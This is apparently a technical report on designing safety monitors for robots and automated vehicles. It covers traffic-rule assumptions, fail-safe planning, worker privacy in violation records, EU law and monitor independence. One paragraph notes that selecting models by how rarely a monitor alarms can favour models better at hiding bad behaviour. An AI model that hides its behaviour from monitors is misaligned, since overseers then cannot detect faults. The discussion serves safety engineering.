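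Traffic rules further reduce the places that a vehicle is predicted to reach. *Fully Automated Verification of Linear Time-Invariant Systems against Signal Temporal Logic Specifications* (2023) applies this to a road with a no-passing sign. Removing only the forbidden stretch of road would leave places beyond it that a driver could reach only by passing illegally, so those have to be removed too. Similarly, if the planner assumes that a worker at the bench stays out of the marked zone, it can also rule out that the worker will appear on the far side within a second. Once the worker has crossed the zone, the planner has to allow for the worker entering it again and for the worker appearing on the far side.

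#### What changes after a breach

Each assumption excludes some places, and the prediction contains only the places that none of them excludes. Withdrawing an assumption can therefore enlarge the predicted area but never shrink it. These are some of the assumptions:

| Assumption | Normal setting | After a breach |
|---|---|---|
| Speed limit | Vehicles drive at up to 1.2 times the limit | The observed multiple plus 0.1 |
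| Acceleration | At most 8 m/s² for motor vehicles, 3.5 for cyclists and 1 for pedestrians | The observed value plus 0.5 m/s² |
| Reversing | Vehicles do not reverse | Dropped if the vehicle reverses at more than 1 m/s |
| Lanes | Vehicles do not enter lanes for oncoming traffic | They may use any lane. After another breach, they may leave the road |
| Right of way | Road users yield when they have to | Dropped |

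For example, where the limit is 50 kilometres per hour, the software assumes that cars drive at up to 60. If it measures a car at 70, it raises the assumed maximum for that car to 75. The extra 5, a tenth of the limit, keeps a small further increase from breaking the new assumption immediately. According to CommonRoad's *SPOT*, a description of the prediction tool, the software withdraws assumptions for each road user individually, so one speeding driver doesn't change its assumptions about the others.

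Some assumptions depend on others. Once a vehicle has left the road, the software also stops applying the speed limit, the right of way and the safe distance, because it can no longer match the vehicle to a lane. The software still applies the limits on acceleration and top speed, since they hold anywhere.

Predictions must also cover people the sensors cannot see. Where a parked van hides a pavement, the software adds an imaginary pedestrian at the edge of the visible area, who may be walking at any speed up to the maximum. At the bench, the planner can place an imaginary worker behind a trolley in the same way.

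#### What happened on real roads

Koschi and Althoff ran their software during four drives along a 17-kilometre route near Munich. It made 163,715 predictions for road users that the car had detected and 211,863 for imaginary ones. The predictions for all road users together took an average of about 10 milliseconds per planning cycle. The team calculated the automated car's paths only after the drives, because it did not yet have permission to let the software steer.

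The software had to change its speed-limit assumption for motor vehicles in 0.21% of cases, its top-speed assumption for pedestrians in 5.8%, and its assumptions about lanes and the road for cyclists in 31%. But most of the apparent violations came from inaccurate measurements or gaps in the map. For example, a cyclist on a path missing from the map would appear to have left the road.

Such errors are tolerable in planning, but they would make the same data very unfair as a record of who breaks the law. The planner's data should therefore stay separate from any file about a person.

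### Checking each plan before the car follows it

Larger predicted areas can leave a car without a safe path. Pek and Althoff, in *Fail-safe Motion Planning for Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles Using Convex Optimization*, address this by preparing an emergency manoeuvre for every plan:

1. The ordinary planner proposes a path based on what other road users will most likely do.
2. The verifier uses set-based prediction to find how long this path stays safe whatever they legally do.
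3. It adds an emergency manoeuvre that starts at the last safe moment and ends in a safe state, such as standing still in a suitable place.
4. If it finds such a manoeuvre, the car may follow the new plan. Otherwise the car continues with the previous plan, including its emergency manoeuvre.

The arrangement resembles Simplex, but the verifier calculates a new fallback for each situation. Koschi and Althoff tested a simple version in a car park, where conditions are closer to those at the bench. Their car drove at 2 metres per second, and every plan ended in a stop within 1.6 seconds. When a pedestrian blocked the way, the verifier could not approve a new plan, so the car completed the previous one and stopped. It drove on after the pedestrian walked away.

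Pek and Althoff report that a BMW stayed safe in all 127 of their driving experiments. In one, a foam pedestrian stood at the edge of the lane, and the software simulated it stepping into the road at 1.5 metres per second. The car, travelling at 12 metres per second, swerved into the next lane and then braked to a halt. In another, a simulated car cut in and braked hard, and the real car swerved onto the shoulder. The team also gave the ordinary planner random speeds and swerves, so the result did not depend on a good planner.

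The other question is how often such a verifier intervenes needlessly. Pek and Althoff applied it afterwards to recordings of people driving in afternoon traffic. On the drive with the most interventions, the verifier could not approve 101 of 6,157 plans, or 1.64%. Just under half of these interventions were justified:

| Justified interventions | Share | Unjustified interventions | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
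| Driver too close to the vehicle ahead | 55.3% | Right-of-way rules missing from the prediction | 61.1% |
| Very uncertain sensor data | 38.3% | Numerical problems in the software | 25.9% |
| Pedestrian suddenly on the road | 6.4% | A car that parked outside the mapped area | 13.0% |

A breach recorded by mistake can lead to an unjustified intervention, as the parked car shows. The software couldn't match the parked car to a road, so it allowed for the car driving anywhere and found no safe path past it. The longest unjustified intervention would have lasted 1.75 seconds and slowed the moving car by about 30%.

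#### The first breach

*SanDRA* (2025), which uses set-based prediction to check a language model's driving decisions, guarantees freedom from collisions only if other road users follow the assumed traffic rules. This condition matters for the bench because the software can withdraw an assumption only after somebody has broken it, and by then a collision may be unavoidable.

At the bench, the planner may therefore assume that the worker stays out of the marked zone, which lets the arm work at a useful speed. The monitor must not assume this when it decides whether the arm can still stop in time. The zone's timing budget already meets this requirement because it is based on a worker who walks straight in.

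### When the robot can no longer obey every rule

A person who breaks a rule can also cause the robot to break one. If another driver cuts in illegally, the automated car is too close to the vehicle ahead. A planner that treats the safe distance as an absolute condition then finds no valid plan, not even one that restores the distance. *Real-Time Capable Decision Making for Autonomous Driving Using Reachable Sets* (2023) avoids this by penalizing such violations heavily, so that the planner still finds a path and favors one that ends the violation quickly.

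Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Norm Conflict Resolution in Stochastic Domains*, apply a similar idea to a simulated vacuum-cleaning robot. Each of its norms has a weight:

| Norm | Weight |
|---|---|
| Keep all rooms clean | 1 |
| Do not talk to people while they are speaking | 5 |
| Avoid damage to the robot | 200 |
| Do not injure people or allow them to come to harm | 40,000 |

At each time step, the robot can keep or suspend each norm. Suspending a norm adds a penalty equal to its weight, and penalties further in the future count for less. The robot looks for the behaviour with the lowest expected total penalty, so it tends to suspend the least important norms for the shortest time. If somebody is chatting while walking towards a dangerous spill, interrupting them for ten time steps adds a penalty of at most 50, far less than the 40,000 for an injury.

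The planner's choices depend on the weights, which Kasenberg and Scheutz chose for a demonstration. Adding up weighted violations can also have unintended results. With a weight of 200 for damage to the robot, enough small scratches could eventually outweigh an injury, unless discounting keeps the total down. At the bench, the monitor should therefore separately enforce the limits that protect people, and the planner should use weights only to choose among actions the monitor allows. Those actions must include a way out of a violation that has already begun, such as moving the arm slowly away from a worker who has come too close.

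### What the robot should say and do

Fernandez Castro and colleagues describe how a robot could respond to the person. Their example is Rackham, a guide robot that worked in a museum in Toulouse. Rackham expects the visitor to follow, so it first makes this clear by saying so, and then keeps checking that the visitor is still there. If the visitor stops following, the robot responds in two steps:

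- **Reaction:** it stops, looks back and waits, so that the visitor notices what has gone wrong.
- **Repair:** it approaches and asks whether everything is all right, so that they can continue.

The robot also has to recognise its own breaches. If it drives too fast and the visitor calls "Wait for me!", it should apologise and slow down. The team has not built this system, so the proposal still needs a test with visitors, but it fits the bench example well. When the worker crosses the zone, the arm stops and the robot asks whether the aisle is blocked. The question could reveal the trolley within seconds, whereas an accusation might only start an argument.

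Some breaches take the form of a request, as when a visitor presses the restart button. Kuzmenko and Shvai (2025), in *When Robots Say No*, asked 54 people to rate robots that received clearly dangerous instructions. Each participant read ten short scenarios, such as a supervisor who asks a robot to lift an overloaded crate. In each scenario, the robot gave one of three responses, chosen at random. Participants rated their trust in it from 1 to 7:

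| Response | Example | Average trust |
|---|---|---|
| Unsafe obedience | The robot lifts the crate | 2.84 |
| Empathic refusal | The robot is worried that somebody could get hurt | 6.11 |
| Constructive refusal | The robot offers to bring a dolly instead | 6.20 |

Participants clearly preferred a refusal to dangerous obedience, but the two kinds of refusal scored almost the same. The study did not include a plain "no", so it does not show that an explanation or an alternative increases trust. Most participants were between 18 and 24 and lived in Ukraine. They only read about robots and did not experience the delays a refusal can cause, such as waiting for a stopped production line.

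Kuzmenko and Shvai also trained robots in a simulation. When they removed the robots' options to ask for clarification or suggest an alternative, the share of risky commands that ended in harm rose from 1.7% to 5.0%. The simulated trust scores add little evidence because they come from a model that the researchers fitted to the same 54 people's ratings. A constructive refusal is easy to provide for the restart button, such as "Only the supervisor can restart the line. Shall I call her?"

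People may also blame a robot for its advice. Starr, Malle and Williams (2021), in *I Need Your Advice... Human Perceptions of Robot Moral Advising Behaviors*, recruited 555 people to judge an assistant's advice in a dilemma about a runaway mine train. Participants blamed robot assistants more than human ones, especially when the assistant advised against acting. Among those who read about a robot, 39% rejected the idea of blaming one, and the researchers excluded them. A warning about a marked zone involves no such dilemma, so the result is at most a reason to let the supervisor deal with disputed cases.

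### Should records name workers?

To explain an injury, accident investigators need detailed records of where the worker and the arm were over the preceding seconds, the readings behind the monitor's verdict, and the time of every command. Records of near misses are also useful because they reveal a blocked aisle or a badly drawn line before anyone gets hurt. Detailed records can also protect workers. If the arm started while somebody was already standing in the zone, the order of events shows that the robot broke the rule.

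The same details can serve as evidence against a worker. Pek and Althoff say an advantage of their method is that its users can prove, after a collision, that somebody else broke the traffic rules. At the bench, the employer would hold that evidence, recorded by sensors it chose and installed. Workers who expect punishment have a reason to keep quiet about near misses or avoid the cameras, even by taking a more dangerous route. The records would then be less useful for safety.

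Much of this dispute is about whether learning from violations requires names, and usually it doesn't. Twenty crossings at the same place in a week suggest a problem with the layout, whoever crossed. After an injury, everyone involved is known anyway. Names help when one person repeatedly breaks a rule and may need training, but a supervisor can often notice this without a record, and the monitor's evidence of who it was is often weak. For a workplace like the bench, the better default is to leave names out and add one only when a person opens an investigation.

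A record can identify someone even without a name. If only one person works at the bench on Tuesday mornings, the time alone identifies them. Such a record is still personal data under the EU's General Data Protection Regulation.

### What EU law requires

The General Data Protection Regulation, which has applied since 25 May 2018, requires an employer to have a specific purpose for personal data, collect no more than that purpose needs, take reasonable steps to keep the data accurate, and delete or anonymise it when the purpose no longer requires it. People can ask to see their data and have mistakes corrected. The fields for expiry and later correction help an employer meet these duties. An employer may not simply reuse a record collected to prevent injuries to measure how hard somebody works. National employment law can add conditions.

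The European Union's Machinery Regulation (2023/1230) replaces the Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. *Why you need to update your machinery CE marking paperwork* (Coulson, 2026) points out that there is no transition period, and that the change also affects models already in production if the manufacturer sells them in the EU after that date. If autonomous mobile machinery needs a supervisory function, that function must alert the supervisor to present or impending dangerous situations that require intervention. At the bench, such an alert could report that somebody is in the zone and the arm has not stopped, and it would not need to name the person. Designers also have to check the regulation's logging requirements for control systems before they set deletion dates.

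The AI Act is more complicated because the EU amended it in July 2026 through the Digital Omnibus on AI (European Union, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council*, 2026). EUROGIP's *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* explains that the amendment moved machinery to a different part of the Act, so the technical duties for high-risk AI no longer apply to machines directly. Under Articles 2 and 3 of the amending regulation, the European Commission must instead write these duties into the Machinery Regulation, and they should apply by 2 August 2028. One of them, from Article 19 of the AI Act, requires providers to keep automatically generated logs for at least six months unless other law, particularly data-protection law, provides otherwise.

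This exception for machinery may not cover software used to evaluate workers. The amended text in Osborne Clarke's *AI Act Redline Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) limits the exception to systems that count as high-risk because of the product they belong to. The Act separately lists AI systems that monitor and evaluate workers' behaviour as high-risk, and Tech Jack Solutions says the duties for that list begin on 2 December 2027. A monitor that only stops the arm would probably not fall into this second category, but the system could if the employer used its camera software to rank workers by their violations. A monitor made entirely of hand-written rules may not count as AI.

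| Law | Main consequence for violation records | Date |
|---|---|---|
| General Data Protection Regulation | Specific purpose, minimal data, correction and deletion | Since 25 May 2018 |
| Machinery Regulation | Alerts to the supervisor about dangerous situations | From 20 January 2027 |
| AI Act, systems that evaluate workers | High-risk duties if AI monitors and evaluates workers' behaviour | From 2 December 2027 |
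| AI Act duties added to the Machinery Regulation | Logging and other high-risk duties for AI in machines | By 2 August 2028 |

The six months in Article 19 are longer than the 30 days in the example record. The designers can reconcile the two by storing different data for different periods:

- **Planner's message:** which assumption to change and until when, for 30 minutes or until somebody clears the cause.
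- **Position data and video:** overwritten after a few days, unless an injury or serious near miss leads a person to preserve them.
- **Violation record:** 30 days, which gives the worker and the supervisor time to add a correction.
- **Technical log:** software versions, verdicts and commands for at least six months, without images or a worker's movements.
- **Statistics:** monthly counts for each rule and place, for as long as they help to improve the layout.

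The periods are examples, and an employer would have to justify them for the actual workplace. Access also needs limits. If the supervisor can open the preserved video only together with a workers' representative, both of them know when somebody uses it for something other than safety.

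## How much the monitor may share with the planner

A violation record carries information from the monitor to the planner. Many monitors also use information from the planner, such as its map of the room or the purpose of a movement. This sharing saves money and prevents needless stops, but it can let one fault affect both components. A monitor's *independence* is the degree to which it keeps working correctly when the planner, or something the planner relies on, fails. A *common-cause failure* is the failure of both the monitor and the planner because of a single fault, such as a dirty scanner window.

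### Ten separate choices

A monitor can be independent in one respect and not in another. In Safe-ROS, for example, the safety program and the navigation software use different languages but the same laser scan. Designers therefore have to decide about each of these separately:

| What to separate | What separation protects against | What it costs |
|---|---|---|
| Code | A bug in a shared library, such as one that converts coordinates wrongly | A second program to write and maintain |
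| Training data | Both components missing a crouching worker because no training image showed one | A second set of labelled images |
| Model | One language model that plans a task, lists its hazards (as a model does in SafeGate) and overlooks the same danger both times | A second model to test and update |
| Sensors | A dirty or blocked scanner that hides the worker from both | Another sensor, and rules for when the two disagree |
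| World state | An outdated map or a wrong estimate of the worker's position | A second estimate, usually a cruder one |
| Computer | A crash or overload that stops both programs | More hardware |
| Power | A blown fuse that disables the monitor while the robot can still move | A second supply, or brakes that close when the power fails |
| Communication | A congested network that delays the stop command | A separate cable or radio channel |
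| Development team | The same misreading of a safety requirement | More people and more coordination |
| Authority to stop | A faulty planner that delays or cancels a stop | False stops that the planner cannot clear |

The monitor and planner can also be partly separated. *Synergistic Redundancy* (Bansal, Yu and colleagues, 2022) lists three ways to divide the computing between them: different machines, different groups of processor cores in one machine, or a hypervisor, which divides one computer into isolated virtual ones. The last two cost less, but a power failure in the machine still stops both the monitor and the planner.

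The monitor should have its own connection to the motor drives. If it has to send stop requests through the planner's computer, they will fail when the planner's software has crashed, which is when the monitor's ability to stop the arm matters most to the worker.

### What a shared fault does to the numbers

Suppose that one in 1,000 of the planner's proposals is unsafe and that an independent monitor misses 1% of these. Then one proposal in 100,000 is unsafe and gets past the monitor. A bench robot whose planner makes 2,000 proposals a day would carry out an unsafe action about once every 50 days.

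Now suppose that 10% of the unsafe proposals come from a fault that also blinds the monitor. The monitor misses all of those and 1% of the rest:

`0.001 × (0.10 × 1 + 0.90 × 0.01) = 0.000109`

This is about one action in 9,200, or one every four to five days. Improving the monitor hardly helps:

| Unsafe proposals from a fault that also blinds the monitor | Monitor misses 1% of the others | Monitor misses 0.1% of the others |
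|---|---|---|
| None | 1 in 100,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| 1% | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 91,000 |
| 10% | 1 in 9,200 | 1 in 9,900 |

In the bottom row, a monitor that is ten times as good prevents only 7% of the remaining dangerous actions, while halving the proportion of shared faults from 10% to 5% would prevent 45%. The 10% is an assumption. Designers usually can't measure the true figure because such failures are rare, but they can look for the faults that contribute to it.

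### A monitor simple enough to be perfect

Multiplying the two failure rates, as in the first calculation, is correct only if the planner and the monitor fail independently. Experiments with separately written programs show that this is not a safe assumption. Littlewood and Rushby (2010), in *Reasoning about the Reliability Of Diverse Two-Channel Systems*, explain that some situations are hard for any program. If one program has failed, the situation is probably hard, so a second complex program is more likely than usual to fail too.

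They avoid this problem with a second channel so simple that it may contain no faults. The idea came from the Sizewell B nuclear power station in England, where either of two protection systems can shut down the reactor. The primary system has about 100,000 lines of code, so nobody could plausibly claim it was fault-free. The secondary system is hard-wired and does much less, so that claim was at least conceivable.

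The argument has four steps:

1. The whole system fails only if both channels fail.
2. The simple channel can fail only if it contains a fault. To be cautious, assume that a faulty one fails whenever the complex channel does.
3. The simple channel either contains a fault or does not, whatever the situation. A failure of the complex channel today reveals nothing about which is the case.
4. The two probabilities can therefore be multiplied:

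`P(system fails) ≤ P_A × P_B`

Here *P_A* is the probability that the complex channel fails when the system needs it, and *P_B* is the probability that the simple channel is imperfect. One can think of *P_B* as the proportion of faulty channels among many that engineers might have built with the same care for the same task. This is different from a miss rate, because a monitor known to miss 1% of unsafe proposals is certainly imperfect. Its *P_B* is therefore 1, and by the formula it does not reduce the probability of system failure.

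The formula also assumes that no mistake affects both channels and that the assessor's doubts about one channel are unrelated to those about the other. Littlewood and Rushby put all such common causes into a third number, *C*:

`P(system fails) ≤ C + (1 − C) × P_A × P_B`

They consider 1 in 100,000 plausible for *C* and 1 in 1,000 for each channel. The result is about 1 in 91,000, most of it from *C*. Making both channels ten times better would improve it only to about 1 in 100,000.

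To justify a *P_B* of 1 in 1,000, engineers would need a formal specification, a machine-checked proof and extensive tests with no failures. Littlewood and Rushby would assign only a tenth of that probability to errors in the proof software, and most of it to a specification that does not express what the engineers meant and to gaps between the proof and the running program. At the bench, the argument could apply to a few lines of logic that compare a distance with a limit. It does not apply to the scanner that measures the distance. If the planner uses the same scanner, the scanner's failures belong in *C*.

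#### Mistakes in the requirements

A fuel emergency on an Airbus A340 in 2005 shows how a common cause can lie in the requirements. Two computers controlled the flow of fuel between the tanks, and both had known faults. The one in charge calculated the right commands but could not send them to the pumps. A backup system should have warned the crew that fuel was low, but the display showed that warning only if both computers had failed. Two engines stopped, although other tanks held plenty of fuel.

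Checking each computer against its own requirements would not have revealed the problem. Littlewood and Rushby recommend monitoring a property of the whole system, such as the minimum fuel in the tanks that feed the engines. At the bench, the equivalent property is the measured gap between the arm and the worker. Checking that every program has sent its messages on time is much less useful.

#### The risk of stepping in unnecessarily

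A second channel also brings a new danger, because it may intervene when nothing is wrong. In 1997, the crew of American Airlines Flight 903 were trying to recover from a series of stalls when their main instrument displays went blank. A monitor had received roll rates above 40 degrees per second. Its designers had considered such values impossible, so it treated them as a sign of a faulty data connection and triggered a reset. The monitor worked as specified, but the specification was wrong because the roll rates were real.

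Littlewood and Rushby therefore add up two risks:

`risk ≤ c₁ × (M₁ + F × P₁) + c₂ × (M₂ + R × P₂)`

The first half covers missed dangers. It multiplies their cost, *c₁*, by a failure rate that combines faults in shared parts (*M₁*) with the main channel's failure rate (*F*) and the probability that the monitor has a fault that could make it miss a danger (*P₁*). The second half does the same for needless interventions, where *R* is the rate at which a monitor with a fault that could cause them would intervene needlessly.

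A *P₁* of 1 in 1,000 reduces the first risk considerably. But if a needless intervention is dangerous, *P₂* may have to be as low as 1 in a million. At the bench, an unnecessary stop while the robot drives wastes a few seconds, so modest confidence is enough. Opening the gripper while nobody is holding the wrench could injure someone, so designers should hold the monitor to a much higher standard before letting it open the gripper.

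### A simple monitor or an informed one

The strongest argument for a simple, separate monitor is that people can know in advance what it will do. *Certified Control* (Jackson, Richmond and colleagues, 2021) lists three properties that a car's monitor should have. It should be *verifiable*, meaning small enough to prove correct or test exhaustively; *tolerant*, meaning it intervenes only when necessary; and *sensitive*, meaning it prevents accidents in a wide range of ordinary conditions. A monitor that compares a distance with a limit is verifiable. A faulty planner can't mislead it, and retraining the planner doesn't invalidate its proof.

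Jackson and colleagues argue that a conventional monitor for a self-driving car cannot be tolerant, sensitive and verifiable at once. To be both tolerant and sensitive, it has to distinguish real obstacles from harmless reflections, and software that can do this is too complex to verify. Similarly, a bench monitor that treats every object in the aisle as a person is easy to verify and protects the worker, but it stops for every trolley.

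The strongest argument for an informed monitor is that the right response often depends on the robot's intended action. For example, with the force limit described earlier, a monitor without this information must either interrupt handovers or ignore some collisions.

Better information can also prevent more accidents. In *Detecting Is Not Choosing* (2026), a filter used an exact simulator to predict the results of a robot's actions. It raised the proportion of safe runs by 11.5 to 30.8 percentage points in all eight combinations of robot policy and test suite. A real robot has no exact simulator of its surroundings, so the gains on a factory floor would probably be smaller.

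Bansal and colleagues propose a two-way exchange between a safety layer and the driving software. The safety layer contains only software that engineers can verify, and it can override the driving software. It reads the driving software's intermediate results and reports any faults it finds, so that the driving software can correct them. It can also request help with a complicated manoeuvre from part of the driving software, as long as it has found no fault in that part. In a driving simulator, this layer protected the car when Baidu's Apollo driving software failed to detect an obstacle.

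The design principles in *Architecting Safety Supervisors for High Levels of Automated Driving* (Törngren, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) include avoiding common-cause failures and keeping the two channels coherent, so that the supervisor takes over only when necessary. These aims conflict because the more the channels differ, the more often they disagree when nothing is wrong.

Designers can resolve much of the conflict between sharing information and keeping the monitor independent by considering what the planner's information can change. Information that can only make the monitor stricter will at worst slow the robot, but the monitor needs to confirm any information that could relax a limit.

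Suppose the arm is one metre from the worker, and the planner sends the monitor a message that it will move the arm away at one metre per second. In the earlier example, the protective separation distance was 1.19 metres, including 0.25 metres for the robot's movement towards the person. If the monitor relied on the message, it could leave out the 0.25 metres and allow the movement, because the required distance would be only 0.94 metres. But if the planner is faulty and the arm swings towards the worker, the worker needs those 0.25 metres. The monitor should accept the shorter distance only if something other than the planner rules out that swing, such as a safety-rated motor drive that blocks movement in that direction.

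### Certified Control: the planner supplies evidence

Jackson and colleagues offer a compromise in which the planner collects evidence and the monitor checks it. The approach relies on the fact that checking an answer is often much easier than finding it, as with a sudoku. With each proposed action, the planner sends the monitor a *certificate* that contains selected sensor readings and, if necessary, an interpretation of them. Each sensor digitally signs its readings, so the planner can choose which ones to send but cannot invent or alter them.

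The team tested this on a model car, a tenth of the size of a real one, with a laser scanner. To keep driving, the controller had to show that the road was clear for at least the stopping distance. It filtered out reflections from snowflakes and sent the remaining points to the monitor, which checked three things:

- **Distance:** no point is closer than the stopping distance.
- **Spread:** the points reach from one side of the lane to the other and from bottom to top.
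- **Density:** the gaps between neighbouring points are smaller than a fixed limit.

Each point is evidence that the laser beam travelled that far without hitting anything. If the points are close enough together, nothing wider and taller than the gaps can be standing within the stopping distance.

The density check keeps the controller from benefiting by leaving out inconvenient readings. When the researchers dropped confetti in front of the car to imitate snow, the monitor accepted the certificate because enough points remained. They then made the controller wrongly filter out thin obstacles, using plastic cables to represent fallen branches. The missing points left a hole, so the monitor rejected the certificate.

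The monitor had 32 lines of code, while the controller and the libraries it used had 2,162. The team proved the monitor's code correct by hand and used an automatic solver to check the geometric argument for up to 100 points.

The method has several limits. The monitor can't tell a paper bag from a rock of the same size, and it can miss an object that is tall but very thin. A bug in the part of the controller that writes certificates stops the car even when the road is clear. A planner that turns camera images directly into movements may not produce any evidence for the monitor to check. Bansal and colleagues also object that the check can start only after the controller has finished, whereas a safety layer that runs in parallel can detect a problem earlier.

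At the bench, this kind of certificate would suit the claim that an aisle is clear. The signature should cover the time of each reading, because otherwise the planner could submit a scan from before the worker arrived. The scanner remains a common cause of failure, since it would also sign a wrong reading. Jackson and colleagues suggest a variant that would help, in which the controller sends only the positions to check and the monitor measures them with its own sensor.

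The handover rule is harder because the evidence has to show that a worker is present, and a laser reflection could come from a trolley instead. Giving the monitor a badge reader and a pressure mat at the handover point is simpler than designing a certificate.

### How feedback weakens separation

A planner that learns can come to depend on the monitor even if the two share no parts. In *Distilling Safety Filters for Filter-free Multi-agent RL*, Gadipudi, Sojoudi and Tomlin (2026) trained simulated robots to reach their goals while a filter replaced each unsafe action with the nearest safe one. Robots trained with a standard learning method collided in 98% of episodes after the researchers removed the filter.

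One reason was that the filter turned many proposals into the same safe movement, so a dangerous proposal could earn the same reward as a safe one. The other was that the filter kept the robots away from near-collisions, so they had no chance to learn how to get out of one.

To fix this, the researchers trained the robots only on the actions they had actually carried out, and had them imitate the filter in artificial near-collisions. Without the filter, robots that sensed only their immediate surroundings then had no collisions in 1,800 simulated episodes, while robots that each received data about the whole scene had collisions in up to 8.3% of episodes.

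Other researchers recommend keeping the filter in place permanently. *Provably Optimal Reinforcement Learning under Safety Filtering* (2025) notes that a planner unaware of its filter may keep attempting unsafe actions. It proves that a planner trained and used with the same filter can eventually perform as well as one trained with the safety constraints in mind. *Turning Safety into Competence* (2026) also uses the same filter in training and deployment, so the robot learns to avoid needless overrides. This is good advice while the filter works, but it leaves the robot less prepared if the filter fails. A clean record of completed actions is therefore weak evidence that a planner is safe. The team at the bench should also count the proposals the monitor refuses and test the planner in simulation without the monitor.

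The people who develop the planner can also weaken the monitor. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) warns that developers who choose between versions of a model by how often the monitor raises an alarm may select one that is better at hiding its bad behaviour. The planner whose plans the monitor rejects least often may be the safest, or it may make mistakes that the monitor cannot detect. Developers should therefore keep some safety tests out of both training and selection.

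Ordinary improvements to the controller can have a similar effect. In *Impact of Machine Learning on Safety Monitors*, Terrosi, Strigini and Bondavalli (2022) simulated a car with a controller that kept learning and a separate monitor that used a different sensor. They found that training the controller further could make the monitor less effective, and that a safer controller could even make the whole vehicle less safe.

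A better planner can lead to more accidents if the monitor handles the remaining dangerous situations badly. Suppose the first version of a planner causes 100 dangerous situations a month and the monitor resolves 95, leaving five accidents. The next version causes only 20, but most are of a kind the monitor handles badly, so it resolves just 10, leaving ten accidents. Each new version of the planner therefore needs to be tested together with the monitor.

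Violation records can create a loop even if no component learns from them. Suppose a scanner alarm produces a record that somebody crossed the marked zone, and the planner adds the crossing to a shared map. If the monitor then reads the map as independent confirmation, it counts the same detection twice. In the earlier example, the probability that somebody had entered was 9% after one alarm and 95% after two independent alarms, so the monitor would act on 95% when the correct figure was 9%.

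A wrong record can also lead both the planner and the monitor to allow unsafe motion. If it shows that the worker has left the zone when they are crouching behind a trolley, both will treat the zone as empty. The monitor should therefore store the source of each detection and use only fresh sensor readings to decide that a zone is clear.

### When two systems conflict: the 2018 Uber crash

On 18 March 2018, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The car was a Volvo, and both Uber's automated driving system and Volvo's own emergency braking could brake for a pedestrian. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated the crash.

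According to the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), Volvo's system switched off automatically whenever Uber's was driving. The companies explained that the two systems' radars used the same frequencies, so each could misinterpret the other's signals. They also said the brake module could not prioritize between them if both systems sent braking commands.

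Uber's system detected the pedestrian 5.6 seconds before the impact, but it kept changing its classification between vehicle, bicycle and unknown object. Each time, it discarded the movement history it needed to predict her path. It recognised an emergency only 1.2 seconds before the impact. It then suppressed braking for one second, a delay Uber had built in because it was worried about false alarms. Uber relied on the human operator to respond in such cases, but she was looking down until about a second before the car hit the pedestrian at 39 miles per hour.

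Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the pedestrian's movement. Its emergency braking avoided the collision in 17 of them and cut the impact speed to less than 10 miles per hour in the other three. These are best-case results because the simulation assumed ideal sensors. The NTSB named the operator's distraction as the probable cause and Uber's inadequate risk assessment as one of several contributing factors. It also found that Uber had removed a layer of protection by switching off Volvo's system without fully replacing it.

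Uber resolved both technical conflicts after the crash. It moved its radars to a different frequency and worked with Volvo on rules for which braking command takes priority, so the two systems could run at the same time. Uber also removed the one-second delay.

Volvo's system came from a different company and had its own code and sensors, but it still had to share the radio spectrum and the brakes with Uber's system. At the bench, laser scanners may disturb one another, and the planner and the monitor may send the wheels different speed commands. Using the lower speed can settle most conflicts over speed. The only exceptions should be the approved fallback movements.

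### What the standards require

Safety standards require designers to show that one fault will not defeat the protection, and they give credit for measures that make such a failure less likely. They do not require separation between the monitor and the planner in all ten respects.

ISO 13849-1 covers the safety-related parts of machine controls. In its Category 3, a common choice for industrial robots, no single fault may disable a safety function. Designers must also score at least 65 of 100 points on a checklist of measures, such as separate signal paths and different technologies, that guard against common-cause failures. The checklist has no item for shared training data, so a team that uses learned models has to consider shared data on its own.

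IEC 61508, the general standard for electronic safety systems, includes a method for estimating what proportion of dangerous hardware failures affect several channels at once. Its simplified tables give 1% to 10% for sensors and 0.5% to 5% for the electronics that process their signals. The 10% in the bench calculation is therefore at the pessimistic end of the range for sensors. These figures cover hardware failures but not failures caused by a shared misunderstanding of a requirement.

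IEC 61508 also affects the choice of computer. If safety functions share hardware or software with other functions, designers must treat all the hardware and software as safety-related unless they can show that the safety functions are sufficiently independent of the others. A team that runs the monitor on the same computer as a language-model planner would have to prove that the planner cannot disturb the monitor. Otherwise it would have to certify the planner too, which is hardly realistic. A small separate controller may be cheaper.

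Separation can also reduce the work of certifying the main system. Littlewood and Rushby report that aircraft guidelines accepted a main system two assurance levels below the highest when it was combined with a monitor at the highest level. Törngren and colleagues describe a similar approach for cars under ISO 26262.

The EU's Machinery Regulation requires the manufacturer to define the limits of the safety functions in its risk assessment. It also forbids the machine from changing settings or rules, even while learning, if this could lead to a dangerous situation. At the bench, the planner may learn from refusals, but a month without violations should never lead the system to relax the monitor's limits.

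### Deciding what to share at the bench

The designers can go through the ten choices with the same procedure:

1. Name a realistic fault in the shared part.
2. Ask whether this fault could both cause an unsafe proposal and prevent the monitor from stopping it. If not, share the part.
3. If it could, separate the part or add a check that detects the fault and starts a fallback action.
4. If neither is practical, estimate how often the fault occurs and include it in the common-cause calculation.
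5. Let unconfirmed information from the planner tighten a limit but never relax one.
6. Decide which command wins when the planner and the monitor disagree.
7. Repeat the procedure whenever somebody changes the planner, the sensors or the rules.

The monitor and the planner can share a map of fixed shelves. If the map is out of date, the planner may propose a blocked route, but the monitor's live scan still shows the obstacle. The two programs can also share a battery, provided that the brakes close and the gripper holds its load when the power fails. They should not share a computer, because a crash could leave the arm moving with nothing to stop it. The monitor should run on its own small controller. One team can write both programs if somebody outside the team reviews the rules.

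The four rules then need different amounts of information from the planner:

| Rule | What the monitor measures itself | What it takes from the planner | If the planner's information is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow-down rule | Distance to the worker and the robot's speed | Requests for a lower limit | It applies its own limit |
| Handover rule | Whether the worker is at the handover point | The purpose of the movement and the tool | It refuses the handover |
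| Marked-zone rule | Whether anyone is in the zone and whether the arm is moving | Nothing | It stops the arm as usual |
| Restart rule | The state of the line and who made the request | The planner's own restart requests | The line stays paused |

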